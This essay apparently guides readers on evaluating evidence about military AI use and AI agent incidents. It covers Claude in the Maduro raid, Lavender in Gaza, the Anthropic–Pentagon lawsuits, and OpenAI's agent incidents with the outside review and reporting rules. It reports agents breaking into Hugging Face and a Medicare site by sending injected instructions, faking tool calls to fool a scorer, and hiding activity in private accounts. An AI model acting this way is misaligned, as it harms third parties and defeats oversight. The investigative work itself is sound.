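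Epoch AI makes such estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts. If each chip, with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, the site would have enough power for roughly 470,000 to 630,000 chips. Satellite images cannot confirm the assumed power use per chip.

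A data center's capacity is only an upper limit on its activity. Heat in an infrared image or a utility's consumption data can show that the computers are in use, but not what they are being used for. The same chips could be used to train an unreleased model one week and to answer customers' questions the next, and the building would look the same. The permit names the owner or builder, who may rent the computers to someone else.

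Data centres are poor evidence of military use because the armed forces already rent commercial computers, and an image of a shared data centre cannot show which of its customers are military. The Pentagon has also asked for $4.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for its own AI infrastructure, in a budget line that had no money in the two previous years, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. If Congress approves the request, outsiders may be able to watch the buildings go up and estimate their power.

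## Leaks, insiders and official statements about military AI

People who have worked with a military AI system can describe what it recommended and how closely anyone checked those recommendations. Contracts and wreckage rarely show either. Readers usually can't verify these accounts themselves, so they depend on reporters to do so.

### How reporters test an insider's claim

Reporters first ask how the source knows. An officer who approved targets can describe doing so, while a colleague who was briefed on it can only repeat what they heard. *Anonymous Sources*, a catalogue of leaks from the whistleblower support group AIWI, includes a former Pentagon contracting official's statement that xAI's $200 million contract had skipped the typical vetting. That official would know how the Pentagon normally vets suppliers, but might know little about decisions made after they left.

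Leaks that include documents require less trust in the source. In 2025 Reuters reported on a 200-page internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to talk to children in romantic terms. Meta confirmed that the document existed and revised it, so the story no longer depended on the word of its source, an anonymous employee.

A second source helps most if they learned the information in a different way, because two people who attended the same briefing can repeat the same mistake. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said in 2025 that the company had cut safety tests from months to days. AIWI notes that METR, an outside tester that works with OpenAI, corroborated this.

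Before publishing, reporters also put the specific claims to the accused organisation. A precise denial can expose an error, but a refusal to comment is very weak evidence either way. After the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic said it could not comment on whether any AI model was used in any specific operation, according to Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*. A company that never comments on specific operations would give the same answer whether or not its model was used.

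### Five articles, one source

The raid took place on 3 January 2026. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal reported that US forces had used Claude in it, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The newspaper cited unnamed "people familiar with the matter".

Reuters relayed the story the same day in *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026), but said it could not immediately verify it. Fox News, Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* (2026) and SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* also credited the Journal, as did a Guardian article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. These five articles add nothing to the Journal's report on whether US forces used Claude.

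Readers can easily lose track of where a claim came from as other outlets repeat it. Channel8's *U.S. Used Anthropic’s Claude AI Model in Raid That Captured Nicolás Maduro* attributed the claim to "multiple news outlets", as if several newsrooms had found their own sources. By 10 March, The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) referred to "revelations" that US forces had used Claude, without attributing the claim to anyone.

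To count sources properly, a reader has to trace each attribution back to the first article and check what later articles add. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) added interviews with a senior Defense Department official and several people briefed on the dispute, but some of them may also have been the Journal's sources. Readers have the same problem with Reuters' unnamed sources on the wiki incident.

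### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed insider accounts of AI targeting come from Israel. In late 2023, +972 Magazine, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call described the Gospel, a system that can propose dozens of buildings a day as targets. Four months later they revealed Lavender, which marks people as potential targets.

For the second report, *'Lavender'* (2024), Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. Common Dreams reports that all six had served in the current war in Gaza and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. They are strong sources because they were describing their own work, but none of them is named, so outsiders cannot check their positions or whether they served together.

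The insiders' central claim was that the Israeli army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and officers could adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind them. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* adds that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. A related program, Where's Daddy?, tracked marked people so that the army could bomb them when they entered their family homes.

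An article with six sources may have only one for a particular claim. The most quoted detail, that an officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, comes from one person describing their own habit (Longreads, 2024). The Guardian also quoted an officer who spent 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day, but The Conversation points out that the Guardian's report used the same sources as +972's, so both quotations probably come from one officer. They are good evidence of how that officer worked but weaker evidence of how the others did.

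Applying the 10 per cent error rate to the 37,000 people on the list gives 3,700, which is not an estimate of how many people the army killed by mistake. The army didn't attack everyone on the list, and the "errors" included people with a loose connection to a militant group as well as people with none. The error rate also leaves out relatives whom Lavender had never marked but who could be killed when the army attacked someone at home.

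In April 2024, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. The military thus acknowledged that the system exists and holds information about suspected militants. The dispute is over whether the software itself picks people out and how much checking officers did afterwards.

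There is evidence against the military on the first point. Later that month the Guardian reported on a recorded talk from 2023 in which a senior data scientist from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find unknown militants who resembled known ones. The talk is better evidence than a statement drafted for the press because the speaker was addressing a university conference before the war and wasn't responding to an accusation. It still doesn't establish that the tool was Lavender or that officers later approved its suggestions in seconds.

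The New York Times supported another part of the account in December 2024. Abraham's sources had said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking militant. The Times, which interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order from the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. The claims about the number of people Lavender marked, its error rate and the 20-second checks still depend on the six officers' testimony.

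There is less doubt about the Gospel, because the Israeli military praised the system on its website in November 2023 for producing targets quickly. This confirms that the system exists and what it is for, but not that its targets are good.

### American cloud services used by Israel

The Israeli military also used commercial AI from Microsoft and OpenAI. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported, citing internal company data, that this use in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. By July 2024 the military was storing more than 13.6 petabytes of data on Microsoft's servers.

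These figures measure volume and don't show what the services were used for. Usage can grow 200-fold from a very small base, and both a supply office and an intelligence unit can use a translation service. An Israeli intelligence officer supplied the link to targeting, telling the Associated Press that the military used Microsoft's Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which it could then check against its own targeting systems.

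In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. In the same statement it acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry does on other companies' clouds. Because Microsoft could not check those places, its finding is weak evidence that such use did not happen.

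Three months later the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, with much of the data in the Netherlands. They drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. Microsoft's staff could describe the contract and the storage, while intelligence officers could describe what was stored and how they used it. Three of the officers said the recordings had helped prepare air strikes.

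Microsoft opened another review, and on 25 September it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. It then cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit within the ministry but continued other work for Israel. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's business records and did not open the customer's data. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information the company could not access.

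The journalists and Microsoft therefore agree on the storage and the AI services, which billing records and internal messages can show. Microsoft's findings neither confirm nor refute the claim about air strikes. The difference between its May and September statements also shows how much an internal review can depend on leads from outsiders.

### Who said that US forces used Claude

The reports of Claude's use in Venezuela are vague about its task. SAN notes that the Journal found it unclear exactly how US forces had used the model. Albergotti writes that Claude appeared on the screens of officials who were monitoring the raid, but gives no source for this. Someone could have had a chatbot open to summarise messages rather than to plan the attack.

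Albergotti also argues that Claude played "no meaningful role" in capturing Maduro. He bases this partly on conversations with people at Palantir, who told him that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of a customised application. That range describes Palantir's typical products, not the software used that night. A small component can also matter a great deal, for example if it translates an urgent message.

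The most direct official account came from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael said on a podcast that Anthropic had asked Palantir after the raid whether its AI had been involved. He described worrying that the software might fail or refuse in "the next fight like this one". The remark strongly suggests that Claude had been used in the raid, though Michael did not say what it had done.

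Michael was not part of the conversation with Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he said Palantir had told the Pentagon about it, so the story passed through at least two people before he repeated it. An Anthropic spokesman called a similar account in Semafor "false" and said the company had not discussed the matter with partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". That exception could cover a question about how Claude had been used. Scientific American reports that Anthropic disputes what the question meant, which is a narrower objection than denying that anyone asked it.

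The alleged task is much more specific for Iran. The Independent reported in March, without naming a source, that Claude analysed data inside Maven, recommended targets and suggested what type of force to use. Ma also wrote, again without a source, that the military was still using Anthropic's technology in the war.

| | Venezuela | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Who said US forces used Claude | The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources | The Independent and Ma, without naming a source |
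| Alleged task | Unclear; Albergotti mentions officials' screens | Analysing data, recommending targets and types of force |
| Official statements | Michael's account strongly implies use | The military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" |
| Not publicly established | What Claude did and whether it mattered | Which targets, if any, Claude recommended |

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) reports that the military confirmed using AI and said that humans make the final decisions. The confirmation provides little evidence about whether the AI was Claude, and it does not settle whether Claude was involved in the strike on the school in Minab.

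President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products came on 27 February, the day before the war began, but the Pentagon had up to six months to phase them out. The order therefore does not establish whether the military used them during the war.

### What the lawsuits put on record

The order followed a dispute about contract terms. Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, which excluded it from certain military contracts. The company challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

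Lawsuits produce better evidence than press statements in some respects, because witnesses sign declarations under penalty of perjury and each side can contest the other's claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists facts that neither side disputed, including that intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024 and that the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. It also lists as undisputed that Anthropic's rules allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The judge did not investigate these facts independently, but both parties had the opportunity and reasons to object.

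The other court, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., went a little further. Its judges wrote in an order that the department had begun using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", without listing the operations in that sentence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order.

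The conversation with Palantir also seems to appear in the court record. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations. He later said in a declaration that he was referring to a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. The California judge found nothing in the record to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else. Neither side disputed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had since told the Pentagon he did not object to the use in question.

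The judge described this incident without naming the vendor or the operation. The details closely match Michael's story about Palantir and the Maduro raid, so the two accounts very probably describe the same incident, but this is an inference from two documents. If it is correct, Amodei's assurance is further evidence that US forces used Claude in the raid, because he would have had little reason to approve a use that hadn't happened.

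The record also shows that Anthropic could know little about how the military used Claude. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and its usage limits are contractual promises that it has no technical means of enforcing. The monitoring built into Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. It could not have learned from its own logs what Claude did in Venezuela, which may be why someone at Anthropic asked Palantir. This also weakens Anthropic's assurance to Fox News that it works closely with partners to make sure they follow its rules.

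Private emails let outsiders test the Pentagon's public position. The Next Web (2026) reports that months of messages between Michael and Amodei became public around the start of July. On 2 March Michael wrote the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable security threat. Two days later he sent Amodei a draft contract with the comment "I think we are very close here." The government also backed away from its suggestion that Anthropic could access models already running on military systems.

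The courts have disagreed about the designations. On 27 August 2026 the California judge ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their military work, according to *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant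 it.

Both cases concern the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier. Neither required a judge to find out what Claude did in Venezuela or Iran.

### Boasts, denials and admissions

Officials also volunteer information about military AI, often to promote the technology. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting recommendations in an hour. He was in a position to know, but his agency also wanted support for the program. The figure describes Maven's capacity, not how many recommendations it actually made in a day or how many of those were correct or accepted by officers. A general boast like this is decent evidence that a capability exists but poor evidence about any particular strike.

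Assuming that every word of a denial is true helps show what could still have happened. The US military's statement that humans make the final decisions would be true whether an analyst spent a day on each target or 20 seconds, like the Israeli officer who described himself as "a stamp of approval". The statement rules out fully automatic attacks, which most critics of decision-support systems do not allege.

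An admission deserves more weight if it goes against the speaker's interests. Microsoft's decision to cut off services in September 2025 is a good example, because it upset a government customer and partly vindicated reporters whose earlier findings Microsoft had played down. Michael's admission that the Pentagon had become dependent on Anthropic is a less clear example, because it embarrassed the department but also supported his argument for bringing in OpenAI, xAI and Google.

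An admission that helps the speaker's case can still be true, but investigators should look for support elsewhere. Michael's emails provide some here, since they show that he kept negotiating with a company he had called a threat, as a customer who depended on it might.

### What insiders risk

Insiders can lose their jobs for talking to reporters, and those who disclose classified information can go to prison. AIWI selected 30 anonymous disclosures about AI companies from March 2025 to February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. It says these outnumbered all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. It also advises people to see a lawyer before they speak up, even if they plan to stay anonymous.

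It has become harder for leakers to stay anonymous. OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's emails, internal documents and Slack messages. Staff gave it news articles, and it compared them with internal text to work out who had seen the leaked information. AIWI's entry attributes this to one person familiar with the matter, so it is less well supported than most cases in this section.

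A tool like this makes precise reporting dangerous for sources. Suppose 40 people attended a briefing, 12 received a memo and only three did both. An article that quotes both from a single source could narrow the suspects to three. Reporters can protect that person by paraphrasing, leaving out dates or writing "a person familiar with the matter" in place of a job title, but readers need those details to judge whether the source had direct knowledge. The problem is worst for secret military systems, because very few people may have detailed knowledge of a particular strike.

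Not every anonymous source takes such a risk. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which AIWI's catalogue lists, the six insiders included senior Pentagon and administration officials. Officials like these may speak with their superiors' approval, to put pressure on the other side. An article should explain why a source wants anonymity, since an officer who fears prosecution and an official who wants a better contract have different reasons to slant their accounts.

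Companies can also suffer for asking how the military uses their products. In his memo, Michael cited the Anthropic executive's comment to a vendor as one reason the company had become a greater risk. Other suppliers now have a reason not to ask, and those that don't will have less to tell a reporter or a court.

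## What outsiders cannot see, and who can grant access

An insider can describe a record, but anyone checking the description usually needs the record itself. Whether they could ever get it depends on why it is missing.

### Five reasons a record is missing

Some records were never kept. According to collusion.wiki, the DSEwiki researchers' site, the wiki does not save very short edits. If an agent posted a one-word answer and a moderator deleted the page, even a court order to the wiki's owner could not recover the answer. The only copy may be in the agent's transcript at OpenAI. If the US military really makes no note of AI use in routine strikes, investigators of those strikes may not have even a transcript to check.

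Other records have expired. The agents used ntfy, a push-notification service, to get data out of websites when their tools could not download it directly. The Indian Express reports that ntfy messages expire after 12 hours by default. Unless someone changed that setting, a message from June had expired more than three months before Asymmetric Security published its report on 1 October. Investigators can still find signs that an agent sent data this way, but they cannot find the data itself.

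Third parties hold much of the remaining evidence. From 14 June the agents opened private accounts on urlquery, the link-scanning service whose public reports Transluce had searched, so outsiders could see less of what they did there. urlquery may still have those accounts' records. Microsoft should know who rented the Azure machines that edited DSEwiki, and that information would have quickly shown whether the renter was an outside customer. One contractor can also hold evidence relevant to several investigations. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real organisations' systems during tests involving Irregular, an independent testing firm. Irregular may therefore have records of all three companies' incidents, but it presumably owes each company confidentiality.

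Developers hold the most informative records, including their models' reasoning text. Armed forces hold the equivalent records for a strike, such as what Maven displayed about the school in Minab, and classify them. A legislator or inspector with a security clearance may be able to read such a record without being free to disclose it.

A record can move from one of these groups to another. A third party held the ntfy messages for 12 hours before they disappeared. An investigator who finds a fresh trace should therefore immediately ask every service involved to preserve its records, even if none will share anything yet.

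### What internal records would add

Public traces show an agent's activity from the outside. A full transcript contains its instructions, everything it wrote and every tool call. A tool call is a command the agent gave to a browser or another program, and the transcript includes the program's response. The developer can also look up which model was running and which account started the agent.

| Internal record | Claim it could settle | What could still be in doubt |
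|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | An AI system took part | Whether the agent tampered with it |
| Model version | Which model it was | Whether other models also took part |
| Account identity | Who ran it | Whether someone had stolen the account |
| Settings of the run | Whether it was a product, a test or training | Whether the results later fed into training |
| Tool calls and responses | Part of the effect | What happened on the other side, and what would have happened anyway |

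The table omits reasoning text because such text does not settle any of the five claims by itself. It helps explain why an agent did something, such as whether the agent opened a private account to hide or just to unlock a feature. But a model's written reasoning can leave out what actually drove its behaviour.

Developers can easily disclose which model version was used, but it is nearly impossible for outsiders to find out on their own. In the Hugging Face case, reviewers used internal transcripts to estimate that about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

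Establishing an AI system's effect usually requires records from both the system and the people or organizations it affects. OpenAI could say which commands its agent had sent to an Australian government server, but the server's owner checked its own logs to make sure there had been nothing more. For an air strike, a record of an officer's searches could show that Maven recommended a building and that the officer saw the recommendation, but no log could show what the officer would have done without it.

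### Six days at OpenAI's offices

Outsiders can sometimes negotiate access to a developer's records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms on which METR and Redwood Research staff reviewed the Hugging Face attack.

On 29 July the reviewers agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for this kind of investigation, and OpenAI added one about whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. They planned a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the reviewers back twice, on 5–6 and 15–16 August, after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps.

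For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way will contain too many attackers, so it cannot show what share of the agents joined in. On the third visit, the reviewers received 1,196 transcripts, selected because the agents had used the main message board, whether or not they had attacked anything. Together with the earlier set, which overlapped, this gave them about 1,300 transcripts. They also had 1.2 million entries from the message board, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

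They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. They also could not question the research model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They did speak to nine OpenAI researchers.

To check whether the transcripts were complete, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that produced each one. They concluded that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. A sample of 100 cannot establish much more than that, since a dataset missing the agents that wrote 3% of messages would still pass with no failures about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The check also covered only messages still on the board when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights that probably made deleting messages feasible. The reviewers thought significant deletion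 unlikely but could not rule it out.

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool calls that the agent had faked, so the record showed one command while a different one ran. All the fakes the reviewers found were small tests and easy to spot, but better fakes would have been harder to find.

The reviewers' biggest reservation was that they had delegated most of the transcript analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The reviewers saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have caught it. They used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Few outside groups could afford this without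 the company's help.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The reviewers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public one to 30. In return, the reviewers could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not disclose, and they wrote that it had not. This is a good arrangement because readers can learn that something is missing even when they can't learn what it is. The reviewers also acknowledge worrying that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting anyone in again. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

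The review's scope excluded more than any redaction did. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. They agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, its own investigation, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI staff told them that the company's models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, but the earlier incidents were out of scope. The report, published on 26 August, did not explicitly mention DSEwiki, and the outside researchers published their findings nine days later. Gizmodo contrasts this with aviation and nuclear energy, where rules govern investigations and the company does not set their limits.

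### Eighty-three days in the Medicare case

During an internal OpenAI test, an agent researching medical spending broke into a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, a government agency, ran the site. On 23 November, at a senator's request, a minister tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that show who knew about the breach and when. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts them in order.

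| Date in Australia (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the site | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the site offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

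It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent gained access. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* appears to count from that US date to the Australian date of the email, which adds a day to the total.

Most of the delay came before OpenAI's security team had recorded anything. The team found the breach while looking back through billions of runs, so better monitoring might have shortened the first 54 days or so, but an earlier reporting deadline would not have. The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI said it had spent them "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company has good reason to check before it alarms a government, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later. It then wrote to a public tip-off inbox that staff checked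 once a day.

Public evidence could have given an earlier warning. In public data, Asymmetric Security found a spike of activity against Australian organisations between 16 and 21 June, which includes the day of the breach. The agent had also tried AIHW, the Australian health statistics institute, before it turned to Medicare. Anyone watching urlquery that week could have warned Australian health agencies that automated visitors were trying unusual routes into their data. Another chance came on 4 September, six days before OpenAI's email, when the DSEwiki researchers published their dataset. It presumably included the agent's 21 June post asking for AIHW prescription figures.

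Such a warning would have been vague, because the public traces described so far do not show that the agent read internal program files on the Medicare server or created a test file there. Those facts came from OpenAI's email. An outsider could have helped most by telling Services Australia to check its own logs.

Even the government had trouble judging the agents' behaviour without OpenAI's records. When Australia announced the breach, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said visits to three other sites, including AIHW's, appeared "entirely normal" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Days later OpenAI listed AIHW among the bodies whose websites its models had accessed without authorisation.

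The emails also show that telling the victim about a breach does not mean the public will be told. On 18 September the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". An organisation that has just learned of a weakness may legitimately want time to fix it. It may also want to avoid embarrassment, and an outsider cannot easily tell these motives apart.

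### What the law requires

California and the European Union already required AI companies to report some incidents, so Gizmodo overstated the gap when it wrote in September that no legal mechanism forced them to disclose hacks by their agents. But the reports go to officials, and many incidents are too minor to qualify.

| Law | In effect | Who receives reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
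| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | An office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office | Two to 15 days, depending on severity |

California's law covers "critical safety incidents". These include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Medicare breach almost certainly doesn't qualify. The Hugging Face attack is less clear because agents faked parts of their own records, though the reviewers thought the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff.

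California's reporting law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries. TensorFeed puts the maximum penalty in California at $1 million per violation. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI, and its attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit may reveal more than the reporting law does, because each side in a civil case can demand documents from the other.

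Regulators can also know more than legislators. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress about the wiki while answering the EU.

These laws mostly don't cover military use. The EU's act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It still covers a general-purpose model that a company also sells to the public, but a targeting system that an army builds with that model can be exempt. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and its law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. All three laws place their duties on developers, so none requires an armed force to report that it used AI in a strike. A developer that cannot see its military customers' prompts, as Anthropic could not with the Pentagon,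 may have nothing to report.

### What OpenAI has promised

Voluntary promises can cover incidents that the law does not. OpenAI later said it had kept quiet about the wiki partly because the activity was not a security incident, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. The company then promised rules for such cases, and on 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports.

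Any OpenAI employee can flag an incident, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, but it sets no timetable for complex ones. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face would have been on the complex track.

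The incidents that matter most to outsiders therefore have no deadline. OpenAI puts cases that affect third parties on the slow track, where it promises only an initial notice "as soon as possible". If the 12-day target had applied to the Medicare breach from 12 August, OpenAI would have published by 28 August, 13 days before its email. None of the six reports mentioned the breach, although OpenAI had known about it for over a month. This omission is easier to defend than the late email, because alerting the public before Services Australia had fixed the weakness would have been irresponsible. OpenAI also said the six reports did not cover every case it knew about, so nobody can use them to estimate how often its models misbehave.

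OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on reporting "critical safety incidents" (California's legal term) to outside bodies. Whether an incident counts as critical may determine which process it goes through. OpenAI makes that judgement first, and outsiders see only the result.

Embedded evaluators may eventually provide a check on such judgements. In November OpenAI named four organisations that will work with access to its internal systems, partly to meet a commitment in a voluntary White House accord. Depending on the task, they can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible. ITPro gives their assignments:

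- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it finds.

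This is far broader access than six days with selected transcripts, and an evaluator who already has access when something goes wrong does not have to negotiate it afterwards. But none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI's list of incidents is complete, or to examine how customers, including armed forces, use its models. METR and Transluce have also investigated OpenAI's agents from outside, and they now have a relationship with the company to protect. METR's staff have already described how concern for that relationship affected their drafting.

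### What investigators may look at and publish

Investigators who work from public evidence have fewer people to please, but they can harm others or break the law. AI agents leave working passwords and keys in public logs. Reading such a log is normally lawful, but using a key from it to log in could be a crime, even if done to check that the key works. Australian law bans computer intrusions, and the government's taskforce is considering whether the Medicare breach was an offence. A volunteer who repeated the agent's steps to verify them might also be committing an offence.

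The Medicare agent got in by sending instructions through the site's public reporting page. If a saved web address contains such an instruction, opening it may repeat the attack by sending the instruction to the server again. The safe course is to read the address as text and send it to the site's owner.

Privacy is a problem even with material that is already public. DSEwiki's public logs record visits by people who come to read about the case. Some of the addresses that the researchers attributed to OpenAI employees from browsing alone could be home connections or belong to people with no link to the company. The agents also exposed other people's data. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI was removing user images that had ended up on hosting sites. An investigator who published such an image as proof would expose the user's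 data again.

Withholding the data also prevents anyone else from checking the work. For example, the DSEwiki researchers left out human traffic, which protects visitors but hides how well the researchers separated humans from agents.

One solution is to replace each network address with a randomly assigned label, such as "visitor 17", and use the same label throughout. Readers can then follow a visitor from page to page without learning the address. Publishing a hash of each address instead is unsafe, even though a hash looks like gibberish. The common form of network address has only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so a computer that tries a billion a second could hash them all in under five seconds and match each result to its address.

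Labels alone don't protect someone whose visits are recognisable from their timing, so the most sensitive records should stay out of the public copy. The investigator can keep the unaltered original, publish its hash, and let a second researcher examine it under a promise of confidentiality. Readers then have to trust two people instead of one. METR and Redwood asked readers for similar trust, but here the company under investigation has no say over what the second researcher may see.
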